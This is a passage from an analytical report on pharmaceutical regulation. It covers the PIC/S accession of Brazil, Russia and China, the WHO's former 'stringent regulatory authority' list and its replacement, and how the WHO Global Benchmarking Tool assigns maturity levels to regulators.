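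Taiwan applied six weeks before Brazil and joined two and a half years later, in January 2013. Taiwan has a single national inspectorate for medicines, while Brazil is a federation that divides the work. ANVISA inspects foreign factories and issues the GMP certificates, but state and municipal health authorities, whose inspectors do not work for ANVISA, carry out many of the inspections at home. This complicates almost every part of the checklist that concerns people or procedures. ANVISA can describe its own training programme, for example, but PIC/S also needs to know how a state trains the inspector whose findings lead to an ANVISA certificate. The division of work does not explain the whole difference between the two countries, since Brazil also has a much larger industry to oversee and began with an unreadable file.

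Brazil made two relevant changes shortly before it was admitted. In 2018 ANVISA adopted a resolution, RDC 207, on how the federal, state and municipal authorities share health surveillance, including the delegation of inspections. In August 2019 it replaced its GMP rules with RDC 301, which follows the PIC/S guide. RDC 301 is the clearer sign of PIC/S's influence, because ANVISA could have modernised its rules in many ways and chose the text that its auditors would use.

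### Russia

In February 2010 the PIC/S chairman went to Moscow to sign a memorandum of understanding with Roszdravnadzor, Russia's federal health-surveillance service. The aim, according to PIC/S, was to encourage Roszdravnadzor to apply for membership. On 28 August 2017 a different body, the Ministry of Industry and Trade, applied jointly with a federal institution to begin pre-accession, the optional preparatory stage. The ministry was in charge of GMP inspections inside Russia.

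Russia later moved on to a full application, which involved more bodies. In its 2023 annual report, PIC/S listed the applicant as the ministry, Roszdravnadzor and two state institutions. Russia therefore had a similar problem to Brazil's, except that it divided the work between national bodies rather than levels of government. A ministry of industry also has an interest in the success of the companies it regulates, and auditors would presumably have wanted to discuss this.

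PIC/S had frozen Russia's application by 9 June 2022. On that date, Pink Sheet's trade press article *PIC/S Resumes Assessment Of Countries Seeking To Join Inspection Scheme* (2022) reported that PIC/S was starting or resuming its assessments of all the latest applicants except Russia. PIC/S had tentatively scheduled those of Armenia, Azerbaijan, Bulgaria, China, Jordan and Saudi Arabia for the second or third quarter of that year.

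Russia had begun its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and the timing makes it very likely that the war was the reason for the freeze. It is less clear how the war led to it. European countries had closed their airspace to Russian airlines and Russia had done the same in return, so a team made up largely of European inspectors would have struggled to visit Russian factories, and PIC/S's current guidelines would allow a freeze on those grounds. But many member authorities also belonged to governments that were imposing sanctions on Russia, and they may not have wanted to continue even if travel had been easy. The date of the freeze is consistent with either explanation.

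A technical reason for the freeze would be a finding that Russian inspectors or rules fell short of the checklist, but no such finding is public. There is also no public finding that Russia met the requirements. The freeze is therefore not evidence that Russian inspections are good or bad.

Russia was still outside PIC/S in November 2026, and none of PIC/S's news items that year announced that its application had resumed. If PIC/S counts the six years allowed for a freeze from 2022, Russia has until 2028 to show that the process can resume. Even then, it would face a political obstacle that a better inspectorate could not remove, because any member can veto an admission and Ukraine has been a member since January 2011.

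### China

China's National Medical Products Administration (NMPA) entered pre-accession on 24 September 2021, according to PIC/S (2021). Its rapporteur was Jacques Morénas of the French medicines agency, who had chaired the PIC/S Committee during the FDA's first audit visit.

Morénas closed the pre-accession after nearly two years with a warning that national, provincial and other authorities all take part in enforcing GMP in China, and that the NMPA would need to have them "on board" when it applied. DIA Global Forum's *Meeting Highlights* reported this from a 2023 industry conference in China. The NMPA submitted its application on 22 September 2023 and completed it on 3 November. A few days later the Committee granted it applicant status and appointed Morénas as rapporteur again. The NMPA represents all the Chinese authorities involved, according to PIC/S (2023).

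In a notice published as CCFDIE's *NMPA Becomes the Applicant for PIC/S* (2023), the NMPA said it would use the application to improve its inspection standards, quality management and teams of inspectors. According to DIA Global Forum, it had already announced plans at a 2022 workshop for a standard quality system that would make inspectors consistent in how they carry out inspections, judge results and write reports. It also planned to train and examine inspectors, and to follow the EU's rules on sterile medicines to prepare for the PIC/S evaluation.

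China was still an applicant in November 2026, three years after completing its file. This is not unusually slow, since most applicants take three to five years, according to Hu and Wu, two Chinese researchers who studied the accession process to inform China's regulators. The normal six-year limit would expire in November 2029, or up to a year later if China used all its permitted clock-stops.

The latest public sign of progress came on 30 June 2026, when the NMPA held its annual management review of the quality system for GMP regulation. Its commissioner, Huang Guo, "fully affirmed" that the system was suitable, adequate and effective, according to The Pharma Letter's *NMPA reviews QMS for regulation of vaccine and drug GMP compliance* (2026). The meeting shows that the NMPA now holds the kind of regular review PIC/S expects. But the NMPA was assessing its own system, and the auditors will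 want to see what problems the review found.

### How to audit many inspectorates as one

PIC/S has long admitted countries with more than one inspectorate, in one of two ways depending on how the country divides the work. The Czech Republic has separate agencies for human and veterinary medicines, and each is a member. PIC/S admitted the human medicines agency in 1997 and the veterinary agency in 2005, relying on a European Commission inspection report for the latter. In Germany, the inspectorates of 16 federal states do the same kind of work in different places. PIC/S treats Germany as a single member, which in 2005 consisted of the federal health ministry and ZLG, the body that co-ordinates the states.

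China resembles Germany in this respect, and Hu and Wu present the German arrangement as one that PIC/S would accept. They explain that a country can run its inspectorates centrally or leave them to local governments, and PIC/S accepts either as long as all of them work under a highly unified quality system. They recommend that the NMPA survey the quality systems of the provincial inspection bodies and set up a department to monitor them. Provinces would also audit one another, and those with poor results would receive a warning.

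PIC/S could in principle audit every province. Canada did something similar when it negotiated its mutual recognition agreement with the EU. According to Hu and Wu, its auditors visited about 50 inspectorates in 15 countries between 1998 and 2002. This gave Canada direct evidence about each inspectorate, but it took four years and the resources of a national regulator. PIC/S, by contrast, relies on inspectors whom its members lend for a week or two.

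If the auditors visit only some provinces, they can easily miss the weak inspectorates. Mainland China has 31 provincial-level regions. Suppose six of them have weak inspectorates and the auditors visit three regions at random. The probability that they miss all six is 25/31 × 24/30 × 23/29, or about 51%. If they visited ten regions, it would fall to about 7%. In practice, the applicant would also have a say in which regions they visit.

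The auditors therefore have to rely on the NMPA's supervision of the provinces, so the most important thing to test is whether that supervision works. They could ask for the NMPA's audits of every province and see whether these distinguish good inspectorates from bad. If all 31 had received nearly the same favourable result, the auditors would have reason to doubt the audits. If the results varied, they could visit one province rated high and one rated low and check whether they agreed with the NMPA about the difference. They would also want to know what happened to the low-rated province after its audit. They would learn much more about the other 29 this way than by visiting two model inspectorates.

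A central regulator may find it awkward to report weak provincial inspectorates while asking PIC/S to admit the whole country. But a country of China's size very likely has some, so an applicant that can identify them gives better evidence of a working system than one that finds none.

Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan have the same problem as Brazil and China. Each submitted a joint application from two national bodies in 2025, according to PIC/S. Requiring the bodies to apply together benefits PIC/S because an importing country usually cares about the factory and does not know which of several authorities inspected it. But one weak authority can delay the others. In 2012, for example, a Brazilian state inspectorate could not have joined by itself, however good its work was.

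### The four applications compared

| | United States | Brazil | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-accession began | None | None recorded in 2010 | August 2017 | September 2021 |
| Full application | September 2005 | July 2010 | Before the freeze in 2022 | September 2023 |
| Position in November 2026 | Member since January 2011 | Member since January 2021 | Frozen | Under assessment |
| Time from full application to membership | 5 years 3 months | 10 years 5 months | – | 3 years so far |
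| Known obstacles | Fragmented application; quality system across many offices; gaps on about 22 indicators | Documents in Portuguese; state and municipal inspectors | War; several national bodies | Provincial inspectorates |
| Known changes | Corrections between the two audit visits | New GMP rules based on the PIC/S guide; rules on sharing inspections | More bodies joined the application | Common quality system; training and examinations for inspectors |

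The length of an application is a poor guide to the quality of the inspectorate. Most of the FDA's five-year application passed before the first visit, and membership followed only about 16 months after that visit. Applicants can also do some of the work during pre-accession, which the official period doesn't include. China's pre-accession lasted two years, so if PIC/S admits China in 2028, its full application will have taken about as long as the FDA's, but the whole process will have taken two years longer.

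Being small and centralised seems to help. Malaysia, the first developing country to apply, joined in 2002 after less than two years, which PIC/S called a record. The official who led that application did not later mention publicly having to reconcile dozens of local inspectorates.

### Do applicants reform in order to join?

The best evidence that PIC/S reviews lead to reform comes from cases in which PIC/S asked for a specific change and would not proceed without it. According to PIC/S, its Committee decided in 2005 not to visit Israel until the country had introduced a licensing system. Israel's inspectorate joined in January 2009. The Committee also told Ukraine that it would wait until the country had put the PIC/S GMP guide into effect. Auditors visited Kyiv in March 2010 and found more problems. They returned in October, and the Committee was satisfied that the inspectorate had made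 "impressive efforts" to deal with all the deficiencies. Ukraine is unlikely to have made these corrections between the two visits for unrelated reasons.

The FDA fits the same pattern, since it made its corrections between a critical report in January 2010 and a second visit in August. Hamburg said the application had forced the FDA to look at its own processes and see where it could do better. She was speaking at PIC/S's 40th anniversary celebration, where she was unlikely to criticize the process, but the timing of the corrections supports her.

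For Brazil and China the evidence is more circumstantial. Both had other reasons to bring their rules closer to international practice, such as helping their companies export. China's plans in 2022 did refer to the coming PIC/S evaluation, which suggests that the application at least set the timetable.

Applicants have reasons to make these changes even though membership does not oblige anyone to accept their inspections. Membership has a direct legal use in South-East Asia, where the ASEAN countries agreed in 2009 to recognise one another's GMP inspections. An inspectorate can take part only if it belongs to PIC/S or shows that its system is equivalent. Thailand had already said in 2005 that it intended to apply to PIC/S.

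Reform can be slow even with the prospect of membership. Thailand postponed the completion of its corrections from 2012, its deadline for joining, to 2015. The Committee replied that it would make a follow-up visit in 2011 only if Thailand returned to the 2012 date. Ukraine reorganised its regulator twice during its application and took six years and nine months to join.

All the known reforms concern things auditors can check by reading documents or interviewing staff: a licensing law, a set of GMP rules, a common procedure, a quality system. These matter because an inspector with no legal powers or no agreed standard cannot do much. But none of the four applications has produced public evidence that inspectors became better at finding dangerous factories, and an applicant has little reason to collect such evidence if auditors don't ask for it.

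### What the confidential reports would reveal

PIC/S keeps its audit reports confidential. In 2009 it expanded the password-protected part of its website for members. The Committee agreed to strengthen its confidentiality procedures further at the meeting that admitted the FDA. The stated aim was to help authorities exchange information.

Outsiders therefore cannot find out which of the 89 indicators the FDA failed to meet, how serious the gaps were or how many remained when it joined. They also cannot learn what the auditors thought of the inspections they observed. For Brazil, they cannot see how many state inspectorates the auditors examined or whether the auditors found large differences between them. The Committee decides in a closed session, so outsiders also cannot tell whether a member had doubts about an applicant but chose not to use its veto.

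There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. The auditors watch inspections of companies, so their reports are likely to contain trade secrets and unproven suspicions. An inspectorate will also speak more freely about its weaknesses if it doesn't expect them to be made public. Hamburg praised the "candor and openness" of the FDA's auditors, and they might have been less candid in a public document.

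Secrecy harms members less than it harms everyone else, because members can discuss the findings in the Committee before they agree to an admission. A regulator in a country outside PIC/S sees only that an inspectorate has been admitted. It cannot tell whether the inspectorate met every indicator or promised to correct a fifth of them later, although it might want to treat certificates very differently in the two cases.

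PIC/S could reduce this problem without publishing whole reports. It could state how many indicators an applicant failed to meet at the first visit, how many were still open on admission and which parts of the checklist they came from. For a country with several inspectorates, it could also state how many the auditors visited. None of this would expose a company's secrets. Gouws published the number of indicators the FDA failed to meet at the first visit within weeks of the agency's admission, while she was a senior officer of PIC/S. A US official chairs PIC/S for 2026–27.

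## The WHO's "stringent regulatory authority" list

PIC/S membership concerns only factory inspections, whereas a medicine's approval also covers the evidence that it is safe and effective. People who buy or approve medicines for poorer countries therefore also need to know which regulators' approvals to trust. For about two decades, they have used the category of "stringent regulatory authority" (SRA), which includes the FDA, the European Medicines Agency and the national regulators of mostly rich countries. A regulator qualified through its ties to the ICH, a body in which regulators and drug companies agree on common technical requirements for medicines, and did not have to be audited first.

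### What buyers used it for

The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria pays for medicines in many countries whose own regulators lack the resources to check them properly. According to Macé, Rägo and Ravinetto, in *How the concept of WHO-listed authorities will change international procurement policies* (2021), the Global Fund, the UN Development Programme and most other international buyers accept a medicine without assessing it again if the WHO has prequalified it or an SRA has authorised it. The supplier must prove that the product is essentially the same as the approved one, made at the same site and to the same specifications.

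The Global Fund's rule applied only to medicines for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria (Global Fund, 2010). Other medicines needed only the approval of the regulator in the country of use. If fewer than two qualifying versions of a medicine were available within 90 days, a buyer could ask for an expert panel to consider another version. The factory making that version still had to have passed an inspection by the WHO, an SRA or a PIC/S member. An inspection by a PIC/S member therefore counted as evidence about the factory, but approval from a PIC/S country outside the SRA group did not make the medicine eligible.

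The label applied to the regulator, regardless of where the factory was. An Indian company could sell its tablets to Global Fund programmes if the FDA had approved them, but approval by India's own regulator did not count. The Global Fund even accepted the FDA's "tentative" approvals, which the FDA gives to medicines that meet its standards but cannot yet be sold in the United States because of a patent.

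Other organisations adopted the same test. The Asian Development Bank made it one of the criteria for countries seeking money from its $9 billion COVID-19 vaccine facility, as Devex's *WHO's new scheme to globally recognize regulatory authorities* reported in 2022. Regulators in poorer countries used SRAs' assessments to speed up their own approvals, and some national purchasing departments preferred SRA-approved products in their tenders.

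### A definition borrowed from the ICH

Documents show the concept in use since 2003, according to WHO (2021), but the Global Fund first published a definition in 2008. Its board approved the new purchasing policy that November, and the Global Fund's *Quality Assurance Policy for Pharmaceutical Products* (2008) took effect on 1 July 2009. A regulator could qualify in one of three ways:

- as an ICH member, which covered the European Union, the United States and Japan;
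- as an ICH observer, which covered Canada and Switzerland, the latter representing the European Free Trade Association;
- through a legally binding mutual recognition agreement with an ICH member, which covered Australia, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway.

The definition had some odd results. The Global Fund's 2010 text also named the WHO among the ICH observers, so a literal reading made the WHO a stringent regulatory authority, even though it is not a regulator. New Zealand had a mutual recognition agreement with the EU well before 2015, yet neither the Global Fund nor the WHO named it.

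EU countries qualified as a group. The Stop TB Partnership's *List of countries considered as Stringent Regulatory Authorities* set out whose approvals counted for buyers of tuberculosis medicines from July 2009. It copied the ICH's members, observers and associates. It included Bulgaria, whose inspectorate PIC/S did not admit until 2023. Bulgaria's regulator may have been good in 2009, but it was listed because Bulgaria had joined the EU.

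### Why the WHO fixed a cut-off date

The ICH became an association under Swiss law on 23 October 2015, partly so that more regulators could take part, as PAHO, the WHO's regional office for the Americas, explains. In June 2016 it added observers including the regulators of India, Mexico, Singapore and South Korea, according to the regulatory affairs society RAPS.

This created a problem for anyone using the Global Fund's definition, which relied on the ICH's current membership. A regulator would have become "stringent" by joining the ICH, without any change in how it worked. The Stop TB Partnership's reading also counted observers, so India's regulator would already have qualified under it.

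The WHO's prequalification programme responded by freezing the list. WHO's *Clarification with Respect to a Stringent Regulatory Organization* (2016) kept the three ways to qualify but required the regulator to have qualified before 23 October 2015. The WHO's expert committee on medicines adopted this as an interim definition in 2017, and the Global Fund followed in June 2018.

The cutoff date excluded some good regulators along with those whose competence nobody had checked. Singapore's regulator became a full ICH member in November 2017, two years too late to qualify (ICH, 2017). In October 2023, the regulators of Singapore, South Korea and Switzerland were the first to pass the WHO's new evaluation. Of the three, only Switzerland's had been an SRA.

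The definition also had no provision for removing a regulator. The United Kingdom sensibly kept its status after leaving the EU, because its regulator had not become less competent, but a regulator that lost half its inspectors would also have kept its status.

### How the label helped one HIV medicine

Each injection of lenacapavir, made by the American company Gilead, protects against HIV for six months. In July 2025 the European Medicines Agency's scientific committee gave it a positive opinion under a procedure for medicines intended for use outside the EU. Gilead applied to the WHO for prequalification in August, according to the University of Liverpool.

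Because an SRA had already assessed the medicine, the WHO could use an abridged procedure. According to WHO's *PQT/MED reliance on the work of national regulatory agencies* (2025), the company doesn't usually have to submit the complete technical file, and the WHO doesn't normally write a full assessment of its own. The WHO aims to reach a decision or send its first questions within 60 days. The target is 120 days when it carries out a full assessment with help from the reports of a regulator that has only reached a good score on the WHO's benchmark.

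Even in the abridged review of lenacapavir, the assessors twice asked Gilead for more information before they were satisfied with the data on quality, according to WHO's *Steps before prequalification* (2025). The WHO prequalified the injection and the accompanying tablets on 6 October, 36 days after accepting the application, according to its *First lenacapavirs prequalified* (2025).

National approvals were also quick. Zambia's regulator approved lenacapavir on 4 November after 12 working days, and Zimbabwe's took 18, according to NextBillion's *Lenacapavir Approved in Zambia and Zimbabwe in Record Time* (2025). Both drew on assessments shared through the WHO's collaborative registration procedure, in which a trusted regulator or the WHO gives its reports to the country's regulator. By December the first doses for public programmes had arrived in Zambia and Eswatini, and the Global Fund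 and other organisations planned to supply at least 2 million people over three years, according to the HIV prevention group AVAC (2025).

Tarrafeta (2025), in *Prequalifying the Qualified*, asked why the WHO had reviewed lenacapavir at all. The American and European regulators had approved the same product from the same factories, and the WHO had made no new inspection. She argued that the WHO should spend its effort on medicines from countries with weak oversight, and on products its programme neglects, such as antibiotics.

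Her objection is persuasive on purchasing, because the Global Fund had accepted this kind of European opinion without prequalification since at least 2010. The WHO can partly answer it on national approvals. Until recently the WHO could only list such a product under the European agency's reference number, with no review of its own. Under the new procedure it can also give national regulators its own report, which may reassure those that want more than a European opinion. But the WHO already had a procedure for sharing SRAs' reports with national regulators, so Zambia and Zimbabwe might have granted approval nearly as quickly without prequalification.

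### Was ICH membership a good test of competence?

In a presentation to an American expert committee, *WHO Global Benchmarking Tool* (2019), Mike Ward of the WHO noted that the ICH is a harmonisation initiative with no remit or competence to assess regulatory capacity. Its members agree, for example, on the format of an application to sell a medicine, but a regulator can adopt that format and still have inspectors who miss contamination.

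The WHO and the Global Fund did not evaluate regulators themselves before calling them stringent regulatory authorities (SRAs). *WHO-listed authorities (WLA) framework* (2024), a study by WHO staff, includes this lack of evaluation among the criticisms that damaged the category's credibility. Many SRAs had passed PIC/S audits for other reasons, but the SRA definition didn't require them to.

Critics also objected that a single label covered every function and product. Approving a new cancer drug, inspecting a tablet factory and tracking side effects are different jobs, and a regulator may do one much better than another. Of the 36 countries with SRA status in 2022, for example, only 14 also had a regulator that the WHO had recognised for vaccines under separate criteria. The other 22 were not necessarily bad at regulating vaccines, since many may never have needed the WHO's recognition, but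 a buyer could not have learned anything about their vaccine work from the SRA label.

Geography made the list harder to defend. Of the 36 countries, 32 were European and the others were the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia. Macé and her colleagues say it is inaccurate, though understandable, to think that a regulator had to be in the industrialised north to count as stringent. In practice, no regulator elsewhere could join the list, however well it performed. The word "stringent" added to the offence by implying that other regulators were lax.

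The list was still a reasonable choice in 2008. The WHO had been assessing regulators since 1997, first for vaccines and later for medicines, but it did not have a single tool for both until 2016. The Global Fund needed a rule that a purchasing officer could apply immediately, and ICH membership was easy to check and left little room for argument. Buyers also did not have to work out whether a regulator's status covered a particular product, as they may have to with a list that varies by function.

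Drug companies liked this simplicity. In 2023 Prisha Patel of Pfizer, speaking for the industry federation IFPMA, compared SRAs to a jeep that can handle any terrain and warned that the new system would need more careful navigation, according to slides in WHO's *Regulatory Updates* (2023). She also cited the SRAs' record with complex products. Companies have an interest in keeping the regulators they already deal with, but the record is real. The WHO's first prequalified medicines came mainly through the SRA route, according to WHO's *Procedure to enable national registration of products prequalified* (2025).

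That record comes mostly from a few agencies, however. The WHO lets ten agencies support an application without sending their unredacted reports, because their approvals have led to many prequalifications over many years. They are the European Medicines Agency, the FDA and the regulators of Australia, Belgium, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Their record is good evidence about these ten but weak evidence about the regulators of Malta or Liechtenstein, which had the same label.

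Former SRAs have done well in WHO evaluations. Switzerland passed in 2023, and Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom passed in August 2025, according to PAHO (2025). But the WHO has a shortened evaluation for former SRAs that leaves out tools such as observed inspections, so a pass is weaker evidence than it would be for a newcomer.

A list like this can wrongly leave out a good regulator or include a bad one. Leaving out Singapore meant that companies and buyers had to spend time on a further assessment of products its regulator had already approved. Including a careless regulator could have harmed patients. The SRA list probably left out good regulators more often than it included bad ones, which suited cautious buyers, but without evaluations nobody could say how many weak regulators were on it.

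### The decision to replace it

At a meeting of more than 360 delegates in Cape Town from 29 November to 2 December 2016, regulators recommended that the WHO consider dropping the term "stringent" and that it publish more about the results of its own assessments. The recommendations appear in WHO Drug Information's *17th International Conference of Drug Regulatory Authorities* (2016).

In August 2017 the WHO invited comments on a new definition of a stringent regulatory authority (SRA). Even the European drug industry federation EFPIA said a review "makes sense", according to Pink Sheet's *ICH Expansion Prompts WHO To Review Definition Of 'Stringent Regulatory Authorities'*. That October the expert committee recommended a new category, the WHO Listed Authority. At first it wanted to treat all existing SRAs as listed and evaluate only newcomers. This would have avoided disrupting trade, but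 most authorities on the list would still have qualified through ICH membership.

The WHO later dropped automatic listing. Its 2021 policy requires every regulator that wants to be listed to provide evidence of its performance. The policy also lets each buyer or regulator decide how to use the list, so the WHO cannot oblige the Global Fund or anyone else to trust a newly listed authority.

Buyers could not wait for dozens of evaluations, so the WHO published a temporary list, the *List of transitional WLAs*, valid from 31 March 2022 to 31 March 2027. It covers 56 countries and the EU's regional system, and combines the SRAs with regulators that had qualified under other schemes. Some countries qualified in several ways. The table counts each of these once, as an SRA if it had that status.

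| Basis for inclusion | Countries | Products covered |
|---|---|---|
| SRA status | 36: the 27 EU countries, Australia, Canada, Iceland, Japan, Liechtenstein, Norway, Switzerland, the UK and the US | Medicines; also vaccines for 14 |
| WHO benchmark, maturity level 3 or 4 out of 4 | 10: Egypt, Ghana, India, Indonesia, Nigeria, Serbia, Singapore, Tanzania, Thailand and Vietnam | Medicines for Ghana, Nigeria, Singapore and Tanzania; vaccines for the others |
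| Reference authority for the Americas | 6: Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Cuba and Mexico | Medicines; also vaccines except for Chile and Colombia |
| Older WHO vaccine assessment | 4: China, Iran, Russia and South Korea | Vaccines |

The temporary list corrected the worst of the geographical imbalance and separated medicines from vaccines, but nearly two-thirds of its countries still came from the old SRA list. The WHO stressed that a transitional authority was not yet a WHO Listed Authority and had to meet the same requirements as any other authority. Being on the list also did not change the existing prequalification procedures, so Ghana's approvals did not gain the effect that Swiss approvals had.

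The term "stringent regulatory authority" (SRA) is still used despite the decision to abolish it. The Global Fund's board recognised WHO Listed Authorities in November 2023, according to a Global Fund briefing note, but its revised policies still referred to SRAs as well. The WHO's own procedure for lenacapavir, introduced in 2025, has "Stringent Regulatory Authorities" in its title.

The WHO still uses membership of a harmonisation body as a convenient starting point. In July 2026 it published a transitional list for medical devices, with 11 national regulators and a European network. It compiled the list from the regulators its prequalification programme already recognised and the management committee of the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, one such body (WHO, 2026).

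## How the WHO scores a regulator with its Global Benchmarking Tool

The WHO needed a common way to measure regulators before it could replace the "stringent" label with a list based on performance. It mainly uses the Global Benchmarking Tool (GBT), a long checklist that ranges from a country's medicines law to its laboratories. Assessors score each item, and the scores give the regulator a maturity level from 1 to 4. Reaching level 3 makes a regulator eligible for a further evaluation of its actual work, but does not by itself put it on the WHO's new list.

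Benchmarking is voluntary. According to the tool's manual (WHO, 2023), countries commonly ask for it to learn what to improve or to gain official recognition.

### Functions, sub-indicators and levels

The GBT has four layers. The top layer is the national regulatory system, meaning the legal and organisational framework, and the functions the framework supports. Seven functions apply to all medical products: approving products, monitoring side effects, watching the market for bad products, licensing companies, inspecting them, testing samples and overseeing clinical trials. For vaccines, the authority has an eighth function, lot release, which means evaluating each batch before anyone uses it.

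Each function has indicators, which group related sub-indicators. Assessors score only the sub-indicators, and each one has a fact sheet that explains what to look for and how to score it. The national system alone has 60 sub-indicators, and the whole tool has about 260 items, according to allAfrica's *How Could More Efficient Use of Reliance Improve Access*.

Every sub-indicator belongs to one of four maturity levels, which the WHO adapted from ISO 9004, an international standard for managing organisations.

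| Level | ISO 9004 term | What it means for a regulator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No formal approach | Some elements of a regulatory system exist |
| 2 | Reactive approach | The system is evolving and performs essential functions only in part |
| 3 | Stable formal system approach | The system is stable, well-functioning and integrated |
| 4 | Continual improvement emphasised | The system performs at an advanced level and keeps improving |

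The WHO's member states have set Level 3 as the target for medicines and vaccines. The WHO accepts that some poor countries cannot realistically reach it in every function. It advises them to concentrate on a few critical functions, such as licensing and market surveillance, and to rely heavily on other regulators for the rest.

### From scores to a level

An assessor gives each sub-indicator one of four scores. "Not implemented" (0) means the regulator has shown no evidence. "Ongoing implementation" (0.25) means it has started work or has only some of the required parts. "Partially implemented" (0.75) is a misleading name, because it means the regulator does everything the item requires but began only recently. "Fully implemented" (1) also requires a track record. For a recall procedure, a draft might score 0.25, a procedure that staff first used last month 0.75, and one they had used for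 years 1.

The obvious next step would be to average the scores, but the WHO determines the level by counting how many items have each score.

| Level | Items that need full implementation | Items that may be ongoing or partial | Items that may be "not implemented" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% of level 1 and 2 items | 5% of level 1 and 2 items | None |
| 3 | All level 1 and 2 items, and 90% of level 3 items | 10% of level 3 items | None |
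| 4 | All level 1, 2 and 3 items, and 80% of level 4 items | 20% of level 4 items | None |

A function that misses level 2 gets level 1, the lowest. The difference between "ongoing" (0.25) and "partial" (0.75) does not affect this result.

The national regulatory system, for example, has 4 sub-indicators at level 1, 7 at level 2, 27 at level 3 and 22 at level 4. To reach level 3, a regulator has to satisfy the assessors on the 38 sub-indicators in levels 1 to 3. Suppose four regulators have fully implemented all 38 except for the shortfalls below.

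| Regulator | Shortfall | Average score on the 38 items | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One level 2 item ongoing | 98.0% | 2 |
| B | One level 3 item not implemented | 97.4% | 2 |
| C | One level 2 item not implemented | 97.4% | 1 |
| D | Two level 3 items ongoing | 96.1% | 3 |

Regulator D has the lowest average and the highest level. Regulator C does 37 of 38 things properly and still ends up at the bottom of the scale. A strong average therefore cannot hide a failed item. (The manual puts a tenth of the 27 level 3 items at 2.2 when it is 2.7, but its limit of two shortfalls is right: with three, only 24 of 27 would be complete, or 89%.)

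The rule for combining functions is just as strict, because a regulator's overall level is its lowest level in any function. A vaccine regulator that reached level 4 in eight of the nine functions and level 2 in the ninth would have an overall level of 2, even though its average would be 3.8.

The WHO allows small functions some leniency. Product approval has only eight items at levels 1 and 2, and 5% of eight is less than one, so the WHO rounds the allowance up to one item. It also applies the 5% limit to all functions combined, to stop a regulator from using this allowance in every function. A regulator that reaches level 3 with unfinished items must have a plan to complete them within a year.

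Two regulators with "level 3 for vaccines" may have passed quite different tests, because the scope of the evaluation varies. Assessors can mark certain items "not applicable", which removes them from the count, and the WHO can leave out whole functions. If a country gets its vaccines through the United Nations, for example, the evaluation can omit lot release and laboratory testing, since the producing country does both. The WHO's announcements therefore distinguish countries that produce vaccines from those that only import them.

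In its revised policy on listed authorities, WHO estimated in 2025 that two out of three national regulators were below level 3. The share has changed little in recent years. Citing a WHO report for 2022–2023, allAfrica put the number of well-functioning regulators at 58, or about 30% of WHO's 194 member states. Because of the lowest-function rule, some regulators rated below level 3 may do most of their work well.

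### One fact sheet: is the regulator independent?

Sub-indicator RS02.04 measures whether the regulator is independent of the people who research, make, distribute and buy medicines. Some national regulators used to manufacture vaccines, so they were judging their own products. A health ministry that both buys medicines and controls the regulator has a milder form of the same conflict, because rejecting a cheap supplier would raise its own costs.

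The assessor asks for organisational charts of the national system and the regulator, and for the documents that define what each body does. The assessor uses these to determine whether the regulator has any duties in research, manufacture or distribution, and whether it is subordinate to a body that has such duties. Under the fact sheet, for example, a manufacturer's laboratory must not test products on the regulator's behalf, and committees that decide on products should not include experts from institutions with an interest in selling them. The regulator's own staff may do research if it creates no conflict of interest.

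RS02.04 is a level 2 item, so each score has a definite effect on the national regulatory system's level if everything else is complete.

| Score | What earns it | Highest level still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Not implemented (0) | No evidence of independence | 1 |
| Ongoing (0.25) | No evidence of independence, but demonstrable steps towards it | 2 |
| Partial (0.75) | Evidence of some steps to establish independence, which is not yet in place | 2 |
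| Full (1) | Documented evidence of independence | 4 |

The descriptions of "ongoing" and "partial" are hard to tell apart. They also conflict with the manual's general definition, under which "partial" would mean that the regulator had recently become independent. Two assessors could easily disagree about how to rate a country whose parliament is debating a bill to separate the regulator from the ministry. The disagreement would change the score but not the level.

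The boundary between 0 and 0.25 matters more. A ministry that has drafted such a bill can probably show a "demonstrable step". This could lift the country from level 1 to level 2 even if the bill never passes, but not to level 3, which requires full independence on paper.

These documents can mainly establish independence on paper. An organisational chart doesn't show whether the minister telephones the regulator about a particular product, or whether the regulator depends on companies' fees. For example, the South African Health Products Regulatory Authority's (SAHPRA's) income from fees rose from 54 million rand in 2019/20 to 181 million in 2021/22, when it exceeded the government's grant for the first time, according to Spotlight's *How well did SAHPRA do in 2022?* (2022). Spotlight warned that SAHPRA needed enough public money to resist influence from the companies that pay it. Spotlight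 also reported that SAHPRA had faced protests and lawsuits over COVID-19 products and had defended its decisions in court, which is better evidence of independence than a chart.

### The visit and the development plan

The regulator first scores itself and uploads its evidence, and the WHO checks whether the scores look justified. A team then visits, typically for five days. As in PIC/S, most of the expertise comes from other countries' regulators, but a WHO staff member leads the team and has the final say on scores. The regulator can object to any outside assessor if it gives a good reason.

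Assessors must make at least one recommendation for every sub-indicator that the regulator has not fully implemented. These recommendations form the basis of an institutional development plan, which normally covers two to three years. The plan sets out what the regulator will do about each gap, who will do it, the deadline, the approximate cost and where the money might come from. The regulator is responsible for carrying out the plan, although the WHO often helps to find experts or donors.

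After the visit, the regulator has 20 working days to comment on the draft report. It can send evidence that it has corrected a fault since the assessors left, and the WHO may change the score. A published level can therefore reflect corrections made after the visit. For example, the WHO visited Nigeria's regulator, NAFDAC, in November 2024 for its second round. The WHO then held five meetings on the development plan between February and April 2025 and confirmed level 3 as of 30 June 2025, once NAFDAC had carried out "all critical recommendations", according to TheCable's *NAFDAC maintains WHO maturity level for regulation of medicines, vaccines*.

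This arrangement gives regulators a strong reason to fix problems quickly. It also means that the WHO helps regulators fix their shortcomings and then decides whether they have done so, whereas PIC/S avoids acting as a consultant to its applicants. To limit the conflict of interest, the WHO says that nobody who has given a regulator technical support should join the team that formally assesses it. But the WHO itself still has an interest in seeing its support succeed.

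### South Africa's benchmarking

SAHPRA replaced the old Medicines Control Council in February 2018 and scored itself with the GBT in 2019. It did so again with the WHO's help in 2021, as Down To Earth's *South African Health Products Regulatory Authority ranked at maturity level 3* reported. A formal mission followed in September 2022, and in October the WHO announced that South Africa had reached level 3 for vaccines. The WHO rated lot release, which a national laboratory in Bloemfontein carries out, at level 4, but the overall result stayed at 3 because the lowest-scoring function determines it.

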